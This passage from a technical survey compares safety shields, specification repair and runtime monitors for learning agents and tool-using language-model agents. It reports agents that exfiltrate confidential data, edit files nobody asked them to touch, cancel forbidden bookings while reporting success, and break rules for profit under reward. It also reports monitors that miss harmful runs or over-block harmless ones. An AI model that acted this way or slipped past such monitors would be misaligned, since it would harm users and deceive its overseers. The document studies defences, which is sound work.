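The left side lists assumptions about the environment, and the right side lists what the agent guarantees in return. On each side, θ describes the start, ρ restricts each step, and J is a goal that must come true again and again. Either side can have several such goals. For the wet robot, an assumption could be that the dryer door opens again and again, and the guarantees could be that the robot never charges while wet and charges again and again.

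Synthesising a controller from an arbitrary LTL formula can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length, but GR(1) synthesis takes polynomial time, which makes it practical to recompute a shield during deployment. According to *INPROVF*, software can also generate parts of the specification, such as the rule that an object can't be in two places at once, from the robot's skills and surroundings. The user then adds the task.

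The winning region now contains the states from which the agent can obey its step rules and keep reaching its goals, provided the assumptions hold. On the earlier map with a dry footbridge from S to C and no dryer, a safety shield lets the robot step into the water. If the guarantees include charging repeatedly, every wet state lies outside the winning region, so the shield blocks that step, as a nonblocking supervisor would. The GR(1) condition is stricter than nonblocking because the agent must be able to force success, not just have a chance of it.

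Like the shields described earlier, this one keeps the goal achievable but doesn't make the agent pursue it. Only the reward gives a dry robot at S an incentive to cross the bridge.

### Repairing a specification after an assumption fails

A GR(1) shield guarantees nothing once an assumption is false. The adaptive shield therefore uses a repair method from Buckworth, Alrajeh and colleagues, in *Adapting specifications for reactive controllers*. A monitor compares each step with the assumptions that it can check. When one fails, the system pauses the agent and works through these steps:

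1. A learning program weakens the assumptions so that they allow what has just happened.
2. A synthesis program checks whether the agent can still keep all its guarantees. If it can, the program computes a new winning region and the agent continues.
3. If it can't, the synthesis program finds a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to force a failure. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
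4. The two programs repeat step 3 until the agent can keep the remaining guarantees, then build a new shield.

The learning program searches for logical formulas that fit the recorded run and the counter-strategies, without querying people. The paper proves that after a sound repair, the agent's current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent doesn't deadlock. However, the proof concerns the repaired specification and doesn't show that anyone would have approved the repair.

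### Minepump

The first test was Minepump, a simulated mine in which a pump has to control the water level. Running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The original specification has two rules:

- If the water is high, the pump must run on the next step.
- If there is methane, the pump must be off on the next step.

It assumes that high water and methane never occur together and that two consecutive steps of pumping clear high water. The researchers trained their agents in a mine where the first assumption held and evaluated them in one where it could fail. The reward was always negative, with penalties for high water, for switching the pump and for electricity, whose price varied between 1 and 4 per step of pumping. An agent could save money by pumping early, while electricity was cheap.

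When high water and methane occur together, the two rules require opposite actions at the next step. Weakening the assumption cannot remove this contradiction, because any weaker assumption would still have to allow the event that caused it. The repair drops the assumption and changes the pumping rule so that the pump must run if the water is high and there is no methane.

The table gives the results in deployment. An episode counts as a success if it satisfies the methane rule and the conditional pumping rule throughout.

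| Controller | Successful episodes | Mean reward | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 | none |
| Learning agent, static shield with both original rules | 0% | −747 | 40% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 | 19% |
| Fixed controller, original rules | 0% | −821 | none |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 | none |

When its rules contradicted each other, the static shield let the agent's choice through. This happened rarely enough that the run stayed in the winning region for 99% of steps, but one wrong step is enough to fail an episode. The adaptive shield fixed this with little loss of reward, since the gap of 18 is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The fixed repaired controller complied equally well but earned 253 less reward than the agent with the adaptive shield, because it pumps only when a rule requires it and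 ignores the price of electricity. These results support giving a learning agent a permissive shield instead of replacing it with a fixed controller.

These results are much weaker evidence about progress, because the success measure includes only the two step rules. The researchers separately specified a recurring goal that high water must always clear eventually. No controller could guarantee this under the original assumptions, because an opponent could keep the mine full of methane forever. The researchers could prove progress only after assuming that the mine would keep having methane-free intervals of at least two steps, which is long enough for the pump to clear the water.

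In the simulation, this assumption holds with probability one, because methane clears with probability 1/4 on each step and a methane-free step is followed by another with probability 5/6. In a real mine with a blocked air vent, methane might never clear. The monitor can't detect this, because however long the methane has lasted, it could still clear later. The researchers suggest issuing a warning after a long wait, but the failed assumption would not trigger a repair.

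### Seaquest

The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and shoots enemies while its oxygen runs down. The specification requires the submarine never to run out of oxygen and to keep rescuing divers at each of four depths. It assumes that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the evaluation the rate doubled when the tank fell to 48 of its 64 units.

| Method | Episodes without running out of oxygen | Mean reward | Override rate |
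|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0.0 | none |
| Naive shield, based on oxygen but not depth | 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Static shield | 0% | 0.0 | 8% |
| Adaptive shield | 100% | 58.8 | 6% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 100% | 75.6 | 5% |

Constrained policy optimisation trains an agent to keep its expected violations below a limit, without a shield. It also kept the submarine supplied with oxygen, but earned only 20.0. In the mine, it broke both pumping rules in deployment. The difference between the adaptive and pre-repaired shields could easily be chance, because each figure comes from five training runs and the standard errors are 20.4 and 13.9.

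The adaptive shield's 100% success rate measures only oxygen. The researchers left the rescues out because the shield can't enforce them, and the repair log shows that two of the four rescue goals were deleted. The submarine moves four units of depth per step, so return trips to the divers at depths 24, 44, 68 and 92 take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps. A full tank lasts 64 steps at the original rate but only 32 at the doubled rate, which is too short for the two deepest trips. The repair kept the oxygen rule and deleted the goals for those two divers, which is probably what a person would have chosen. The reward doesn't show how many divers the agent rescued either, because it also includes points for shooting enemies.

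The timing of the change also helped, because a repair that starts after an assumption has failed can't save an agent that is already too far from safety. When the rate of oxygen use doubled, the submarine had used 16 units. It could be no deeper than 64, or 16 steps from the surface, and it had enough oxygen left for 24 steps. If the rate had doubled with 30 units left and the submarine at depth 92, a position the original shield allows, it would have needed 23 steps to surface with oxygen for only 15.

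Even with a successful repair, the adaptive agent's reward fell from about 225 per episode in training to just over a quarter of that in deployment. The researchers suggest that faster oxygen loss left less time to collect rewards, and that the agent may have memorised a sequence of actions that no longer worked. It may need more training to do well under the new conditions.

### What a repair means for a rule learned from people

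Either weakening the pumping rule or letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would have removed the contradiction between the mine's rules. The researchers weakened the pumping rule because they judged that running the pump in methane was highly dangerous.

Suppose people had taught both rules in a mine where methane and high water never coincided. Their feedback would support each rule separately but would not show which matters more, just as feedback from dry chargers doesn't show what a robot should do at a flooded one. If the learning program weakened the methane rule, the new shield would force the pump to run in an explosive atmosphere. The shield would still log full compliance, because it would check the agent against the weakened rule.

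The repair loop can weaken prohibitions as well as goals. If the dryer is removed from the wet robot's building, "never charge while wet" and "keep charging" can't both hold, and dropping either one makes the specification achievable again. To protect the learned rule, the designer has to prevent the learning program from changing it, much as a relaxed product separates hard requirements from soft ones. The loop also has no step for strengthening a rule again, so a prohibition weakened while the dryer was missing would stay weak after the dryer was returned.

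A repair can also discard a rule unnecessarily. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection. One rule forbids the arbiter to grant access while it is inactive, and the specification assumes that it is always active. After a run in which the arbiter was inactive, the method of Buckworth and colleagues deleted both the assumption and the rule. Weakening the assumption to "the arbiter becomes active again and again" would have been enough, and it preserves every guarantee.

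Georgescu and colleagues trace the unnecessary loss to a search that stopped at the first workable repair and didn't consider recurring assumptions. Their new method finds several repairs and ranks them, and in their five case studies it found repairs that kept all the original guarantees. This is a clear improvement for a learned safety rule, but some of the risk now lies in the assumptions. One inactive moment doesn't confirm the assumption that the arbiter will recover, and no finite run can disprove it. A reviewer would need to check whether the new assumption is believable as well as whether the repair kept the rule.

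### Strategy templates and an adjustable push

STARs, short for "strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields", work with a policy that has already finished training and gives each action a probability. They rely on strategy templates, which *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) introduced as a compact way to describe many successful strategies at once. A template contains three kinds of restriction:

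- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a co-live action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to states where actions from a live group are available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

A safety shield lacks live groups. On the footbridge map, with charging as the recurring goal, stepping from S into the water is unsafe because the robot could never dry off. Crossing the footbridge from S to C belongs to a live group, so the robot may stay at S for a while but not forever.

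The shield counts how often the robot has passed up a live group since it last used it. If μ(a) is the policy's original probability for a live action, the shield changes it to

μ(a) + γ · count,

where γ is the enforcement parameter. It sets unsafe actions to zero and subtracts γ · count from co-live actions, where the count is the number of times the robot has already taken them. After rescaling the results to add up to 1, the shield removes any action whose probability is at most a threshold θ, then rescales again.

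Suppose the policy at S assigns probability 0.8 to staying put and 0.1 each to the water and the footbridge, and θ is 0.1. The table shows the chance that the robot crosses on its next move.

| Missed chances to cross | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 20% | 58% |
| 5 | 43% | 86% |
| 8 | 53% | 100% |
| 71 | 100% | 100% |

The robot eventually has to cross with either setting. A user can raise γ while the robot is running, for example when its battery is low, and lower it again when charging is less urgent.

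Anand and colleagues prove that a policy with this shield satisfies the requirement from anywhere in the winning region, for any positive γ. The shield needs the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. They also prove that if the goal is to visit a set of states repeatedly and the agent can get from any state to any other, a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as desired to the unshielded policy's. The second condition fails on the footbridge map because a wet robot can't become dry again, so the designer would first have to confine the policy to the dry states.

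The same condition makes a yes-or-no measure of success uninformative. Anand and colleagues point out that a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability will keep revisiting every state even without a shield. Those visits may be very rare, so the useful measure is how often the agent reaches the goal.

### Tests with a simulated mobile robot

The researchers generated 383 grids of between 5 by 5 and 13 by 13 cells, with walls in random places. In each grid, they trained a robot to maximise its average reward without giving it any information about the goal region. They then added the shield and recorded the robot's visits to the goal region and its average reward over 100,000 steps. For comparison, they tested a naive method that makes the policy more random so that the robot reaches the goal region by chance more often.

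At similar average rewards, the robot visited the goal much more often with STARs than with the naive method. The naive method could never raise the visit frequency above a very low level, because the extra randomness sent the robot all over the grid. With STARs, raising γ made visits very frequent but reduced the reward. This trade-off was steeper in the 189 grids where the goal was far from the rewards than in the 194 where it was close, because each visit kept the robot away from the rewards for longer.

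This is good evidence that the enforcement parameter works as intended, and the number of grids is unusually large. However, random wandering is an easy baseline to beat. The researchers did not compare STARs with the two closest existing shields because their software wasn't accessible. They also used STARs to guide a simulated lunar lander to its landing pad, since the original policy landed safely but not always on the pad. They provide recordings of that test but no success rate.

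### Measuring how conservative a shield is

The two projects measure a shield's restrictions differently, and none of their measures is enough on its own. The adaptive-shield experiments report the override rate. In Minepump, the static shield enforcing both original rules overrode the agent on 40% of steps, and a static shield enforcing only one of them did so on 1%. The adaptive shield overrode the agent on 19% of steps, yet it was the only one of the three that succeeded. Overrides also become rarer as an agent learns what the shield will block. On the map without a dryer, a wet robot that has learned to stay put is never overridden, but it also never charges.

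STARs change action probabilities instead of replacing single actions, so Anand and colleagues measure interference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and shielded probabilities. In the footbridge example, interference is 0.1 before the robot has missed any chance to cross. With γ = 1, it rises to 0.76 after five missed chances. The shield interferes more to get the task done, so low interference isn't always desirable.

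*Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) compares templates without running an agent, so the result doesn't depend on the agent. Template A is no more permissive than template B if B allows every run that A allows, which is certain when A's restrictions include all of B's. This comparison can't rank two templates when each allows a run the other forbids.

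High reward can be a misleading sign of safety. The unshielded agent in the mine had one of the highest rewards but broke the rules in every episode. Pranger and Könighofer draw the same conclusion from the unshielded agent in their lava test. Extra caution also doesn't always lower reward. During training in Seaquest, the mean reward was 377 with the naive shield and 224 with the more permissive static shield.

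Measured safety depends on whether we count steps or episodes. During training, the unshielded submarine had oxygen on 98% of steps and was in the winning region on 74%, but it avoided running out in only 19% of episodes.

A better report would sort the same episodes by safety and completion together. Separate percentages don't show how far the two overlap. If 90% of episodes are safe and 60% complete the task, the share that does both could be anywhere from 50% to 60%. For the wet robot, the report could have four rows:

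| Outcome of an episode | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Safe, and the robot charges | none |
| Safe, but the robot doesn't charge although it could | improve the policy or raise γ |
| Safe, but no permitted route to the charger remains | review the rule, the labels, the model or the goal |
| The robot breaks the rule, whether or not it charges | find the faulty input or stop using the shield |

Researchers need a time limit to measure completion, but for a recurring goal, the number of visits per 1,000 steps is more informative. After a repair, they should score the agent against both the original and repaired goals. Otherwise, deleting a difficult goal could raise the completion rate even if the agent performs no better.

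### Why neither study tests a learned rule

In the adaptive-shield experiments, an engineer supplies the initial specification, and the learning program only modifies it. In the STARs grid experiments, each randomly generated grid comes with walls and a goal region, and users can add more by hand. Both studies therefore measure compliance with requirements that are correct by definition, so they can't show how often a mistaken rule would block a task or permit something dangerous.

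Both methods could still help enforce learned rules that a safety shield can't, such as the earlier rule that a wet robot must eventually dry off. A GR(1) shield could keep the dryer within reach, and STARs could make the robot go there. But if the learner mistakes the old task's goal, such as "visit the green region", for part of the rule, STARs will keep sending the robot to green regions in every new building that has them. Someone has to separate the goal from the rule before the shield enforces the rule.

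In a direct test, people could teach the two pumping rules in a mine where methane and high water never coincide. The researchers would then let both occur at once, record which rule the repair weakens, and ask the same people which one they would have given up.

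## Tests on language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, change a booking or run a command. The model writes a call, reads the result and chooses its next call. A shield checks each call before it takes effect. Nobody has a complete model of what the tools and the people using them might do, so the designer can't compute a winning region before the agent starts.

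### From tool calls to an automaton

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the shield should allow only the first. An automaton can distinguish them by moving from "public" to "sensitive" when the agent copies the inventory, and from "sensitive" to "violated" if the agent then uploads the file.

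The automaton reads propositions about each tool call, such as "copies confidential data" or "sends data outside". One call can make several propositions true. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) that the monitor must read these together as one step. If it reads them one at a time, each call counts as several steps, and the monitor will give wrong answers for rules with a time limit.

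The robot's automaton read the label of each cell after the robot had entered it. A shield for tools has to label a call before it takes effect, because a sent email can't be taken back. Some shields read only the call's arguments and the current database. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and keeps or discards the changes. Kekatos and colleagues apply the call to a simulated copy of the world.

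The shield can then track the product's state during a run without building the whole product. It stores the automaton's current state q, and the real files and accounts provide the environment's state. When the agent proposes a call with label σ, the shield looks up the next state δ(q, σ). If that state is "violated", the shield blocks the call. Otherwise, it lets the call run and sets q to that state.

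### What a check before each call can guarantee

If the labels are correct, this check prevents the next call from breaking any listed rule. The same kind of one-step check let the wet robot into the tunnel, but it is often enough for tool calls because the agent can safely do nothing. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) treats a blocked call as an action with no outside effect. If only the agent's own calls can break the rule, the shield can keep blocking violations forever, so every state in which the rule hasn't already been broken belongs to the winning region.

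Ray proves that a check of this kind can enforce a rule without interfering with any compliant run if and only if the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run, and the automaton can recognise every violation.

The lack of lookahead matters when waiting can break the rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the agent is outside with the stove on, doing nothing will eventually break the rule. To intervene in time, a shield must account for how long the agent takes to get back.

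The shield still can't enforce liveness properties, such as Ray's example, "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment would also interfere with agents that would have confirmed. Without a model of the environment, the designer also can't search in advance for a permitted way to finish the task.

Tool calls also carry data that a finite automaton may be unable to store. For example, a daily limit on transfers to each recipient requires a running total for each one. Ray adds counters to the automaton to keep such totals. If the counters only increase and the rule compares them only with fixed limits, an algorithm can determine whether the rule could ever block anything. If the automaton has two counters that can also decrease and be compared with zero, no algorithm can determine this for every rule.

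Some long-range proofs are still possible without a model of the tasks. Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify that seven properties of their policy hold for permitted sequences of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no file content labelled secret will enter the text that the model reads. The proof depends on Tether correctly inferring what each command does.

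### Checks that raised the success rate

A shield can help an agent complete its task when breaking a rule would spoil the result. Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested this on 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). The booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and report success. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

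The researchers wrote four checks by hand. Three covered cancellations, baggage and passenger numbers, and used only the proposed call and the database. The fourth used the call history to stop the agent from changing a record it hadn't read. When a check blocked a call, the agent received the reason and could try something else.

With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs per condition. In a repeat with 750 runs per condition, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

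Most of the improvement came from the cancellation check. It blocked 161 calls across the audited runs, none of which appear in the reference solutions. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them are in the reference solutions. An average over all the checks would have hidden this problem with the baggage check.

Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the results don't show how well the checks would work on other tasks. The benefit also depends on the tools. In a simulated shop whose tools already refused forbidden requests, adding similar checks changed the number of successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance.

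### One policy for many tasks

Tether comes closer to reusing a rule. Sistla and colleagues applied the same 24 rules to every task in two collections of programming and system-administration work. For each task, they set only the starting labels and lists of exceptions, such as which files were sensitive and which websites the agent could contact. The shared rules correspond to the robot's automaton, and the task-specific settings correspond to its map.

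They replayed 1,590 recorded runs in which the agent was doing harmless work. Tether blocked something in 74 of them, or 4.7%:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file although the task didn't require it.
- In 17, it opened secret files, for example by searching every file on the computer.
- In seven, it contacted a website that the task hadn't listed.

Sistla and colleagues think the blocks for unrequested edits and unlisted websites were justified. If only the other 17 blocks count as mistakes, the rate is 1.1%.

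Tether also stopped all 344 harmful runs. A language model acting as a monitor stopped 91.6% of them and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the monitor Tether's rules, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also stopped fewer harmful ones (89.2%).

These figures come from favourable conditions. A language model drafted the rules, and the researchers refined them using runs from the benchmarks, so the policy wasn't tested on new tasks. They also excluded runs with background processes or other activity that Tether couldn't trace in detail.

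Tether could block longer tasks because it gives the agent a sensitivity label that rises when the agent reads confidential data, and none of its 11 action types lowers that label. The agent is stuck with the label, like the wet robot on the map without a dryer. Under the paper's example policy, an agent that reads a sensitive file can no longer upload even a harmless report, except to approved sites. Sistla and colleagues say they could add an action that removes the label, but their benchmark policy didn't need one.

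Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules by hand for an agent that plans medical evacuations, then reused their structure for one that plans supply convoys. To do this, they added about 40 lines of content, mostly names and categories. In both domains, the shield stopped all nine harmful test sequences and allowed every call in the nine harmless ones.

### What agents do after a refusal

Replaying recorded runs can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a block. Ray proves this with two systems that behave identically when nothing interferes, but after a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Telling them apart requires a closed-loop test, in which the agent can react to the shield.

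Kekatos and colleagues ran such a test with a planner that had not been told the rules. The planner reached a forbidden state in most missions without the shield and in none with it. Four out of five episodes with a refusal still ended in an acceptable outcome. In one of the airline tasks, however, the agent kept triggering the same check and failed all five attempts.

Ray's closed-loop test used language models as judges, with no automaton. The agent ran 949 episodes in each condition.

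| Judge | Calls blocked | Tasks completed | Episodes with a harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 25.4% | 4.7% |
| Lighter | 12% | 24.3% | 3.2% |
| Stricter | 78% | 18.0% | 0.4% |

The stricter judge prevented most of the harm but reduced completed tasks by 29%. The lighter judge's effect on harm could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter judge prevented harm in 34, but five others ended in harm only when it was used. Blocking a call can therefore lead the agent to do something worse next.

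Making a fallible judge more cautious can also cause it to block many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. One judge, calibrated to miss at most 10% of the harmful instructions, blocked 78% of the harmless ones. With a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything because the sample was too small. Each calibration used about half of the harmful examples, and with n examples the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1), however good the judge is. For n = 18, that limit is 5.3%.

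### Starting from a violation

The shield's guarantee applies only if the agent starts in the winning region, but an agent sent to repair a fault starts outside it. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that had to relieve overloaded lines in a simulated power grid. They chose 24 scenarios that needed more than one action and ran each five times. The shield simulated the immediate effect of each call before allowing it.

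The agent recovered in none of the 120 episodes when the shield allowed only calls that would clear every overload, because no single call could do so in the chosen scenarios. Zhou and colleagues' graded shield allowed any call that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload more than about 5% worse. With it, the agent recovered in all 120 episodes. In a smaller test on three scenarios, the agent recovered in all 21 episodes with the graded shield and in one of 21 without any shield. Rejecting poor proposals made the agent keep looking for better ones.

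A single score for the total overload worked less well, with 96 recoveries out of 120. Suppose two lines each have an overload of 10, and a call changes these to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is now in much greater danger, so the graded shield would reject the call.

The graded rule is hand-written, and it would block a recovery that had to overload another line briefly. Its 5% allowance can also compound, so eight steps could raise an overload by 48%. A safety automaton has the same "violated" state for a nearly repaired grid and a failing one, so a designer who wants the agent to recover needs a separate measure of progress.

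### Predicting violations from recorded runs

ProbGuard replaces the missing environment model with one learned from the agent's past runs. Experts choose the propositions and write the safety rule. The software then works as follows:

1. Convert each moment of the recorded runs into a combination of true and false propositions.
2. Estimate the probability of each possible transition as (n + 1)/(N + k), where n is how often it occurred, N is the number of recorded transitions out of the starting state, and k is the number of possible next states.
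3. Combine the resulting Markov chain with the rule's automaton, if the rule needs memory.
4. While the agent runs, compute the probability that it will never break the rule, and intervene if this falls below a threshold.

The added 1 keeps the estimated probability of a rare danger above zero. If a state has four possible successors and the dangerous one has not occurred in ten transitions from that state, its estimated probability is 1/14, or about 7%. After 1,000 transitions without it, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

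The product now has no choice of actions, because the chain describes what the agent usually does. The probability of staying safe may be low because the agent often chooses unsafe actions, even when a safe one is available. The chain can also become outdated when a developer replaces the language model, but the safety automaton would still apply.

In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor intervened by adding a warning to the model's instructions. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its level without monitoring. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The model may not follow a warning, so adding one can't guarantee that the next tool call is safe.

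Wang and colleagues also tested the method on self-driving software that doesn't use a language model. The method warned of a violation up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. They learned each chain from 30 runs of a scenario, far fewer than a formal statistical guarantee would require. Because each scenario had its own chain, the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work on new scenarios.

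### Safety trained into the model

Training can change which tool calls an agent proposes, so the agent may behave safely even when nothing checks its calls. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small language model on simulated office work in which breaking a stated rule could earn more reward than any compliant strategy. One version learned from the task reward alone, and the other also lost 1 point for any run in which hand-written checks found a violation.

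The penalty, like the weight β for the wet robot, makes compliance the better choice only if it exceeds the extra reward from breaking the rule. Even then, training may not find the compliant strategy, or the agent may not apply it on a new task.

To test transfer, Shen trained both versions separately, using only software-validation tasks, and then gave them 32 new resource-allocation tasks. Over 62 runs each, the version trained on reward alone committed profitable violations in 45.2% of runs, and the version trained with the penalty did so in 27.4%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 1 to 34 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The measure excludes violations that earned no more than the best compliant strategy.

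Another pair of models, trained on resource tasks, was tested on 32 new tasks whose evidence requirements changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% for the other model. Both completed all the work, so the first model didn't avoid violations by doing less.

A violation rate of 27.4% is still far too high for a rule that protects against serious harm. Running the same checks before each tool call, with correct labels, could have blocked every violation they detected, but it couldn't have made the agent find another way to finish the task. Training and shielding can therefore be used together.

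### Where the rules and tasks came from

None of these studies learned an automaton from people's demonstrations or judgements. Shen's study is the clearest test on new tasks, but it used no shield.

| Work | Source of the rule | Were the tasks new? |
|---|---|---|
| Ray | a language model's judgement of each call | not a test of transfer |
| Reddy and colleagues | hand-written from the airline's policy | no |
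| Sistla and colleagues | drafted by a language model and refined on benchmark runs | no, though all tasks shared the rules |
| Kekatos and colleagues | hand-written | a second domain, with new vocabulary |
| Zhou and colleagues | hand-written | not a test of a learned rule's transfer |
| Wang and colleagues | written by experts; only the Markov chain was learned | no for driving, with a chain for each scenario |
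| Shen | hand-written checks that supplied a training penalty | yes, including kinds of task absent from training |
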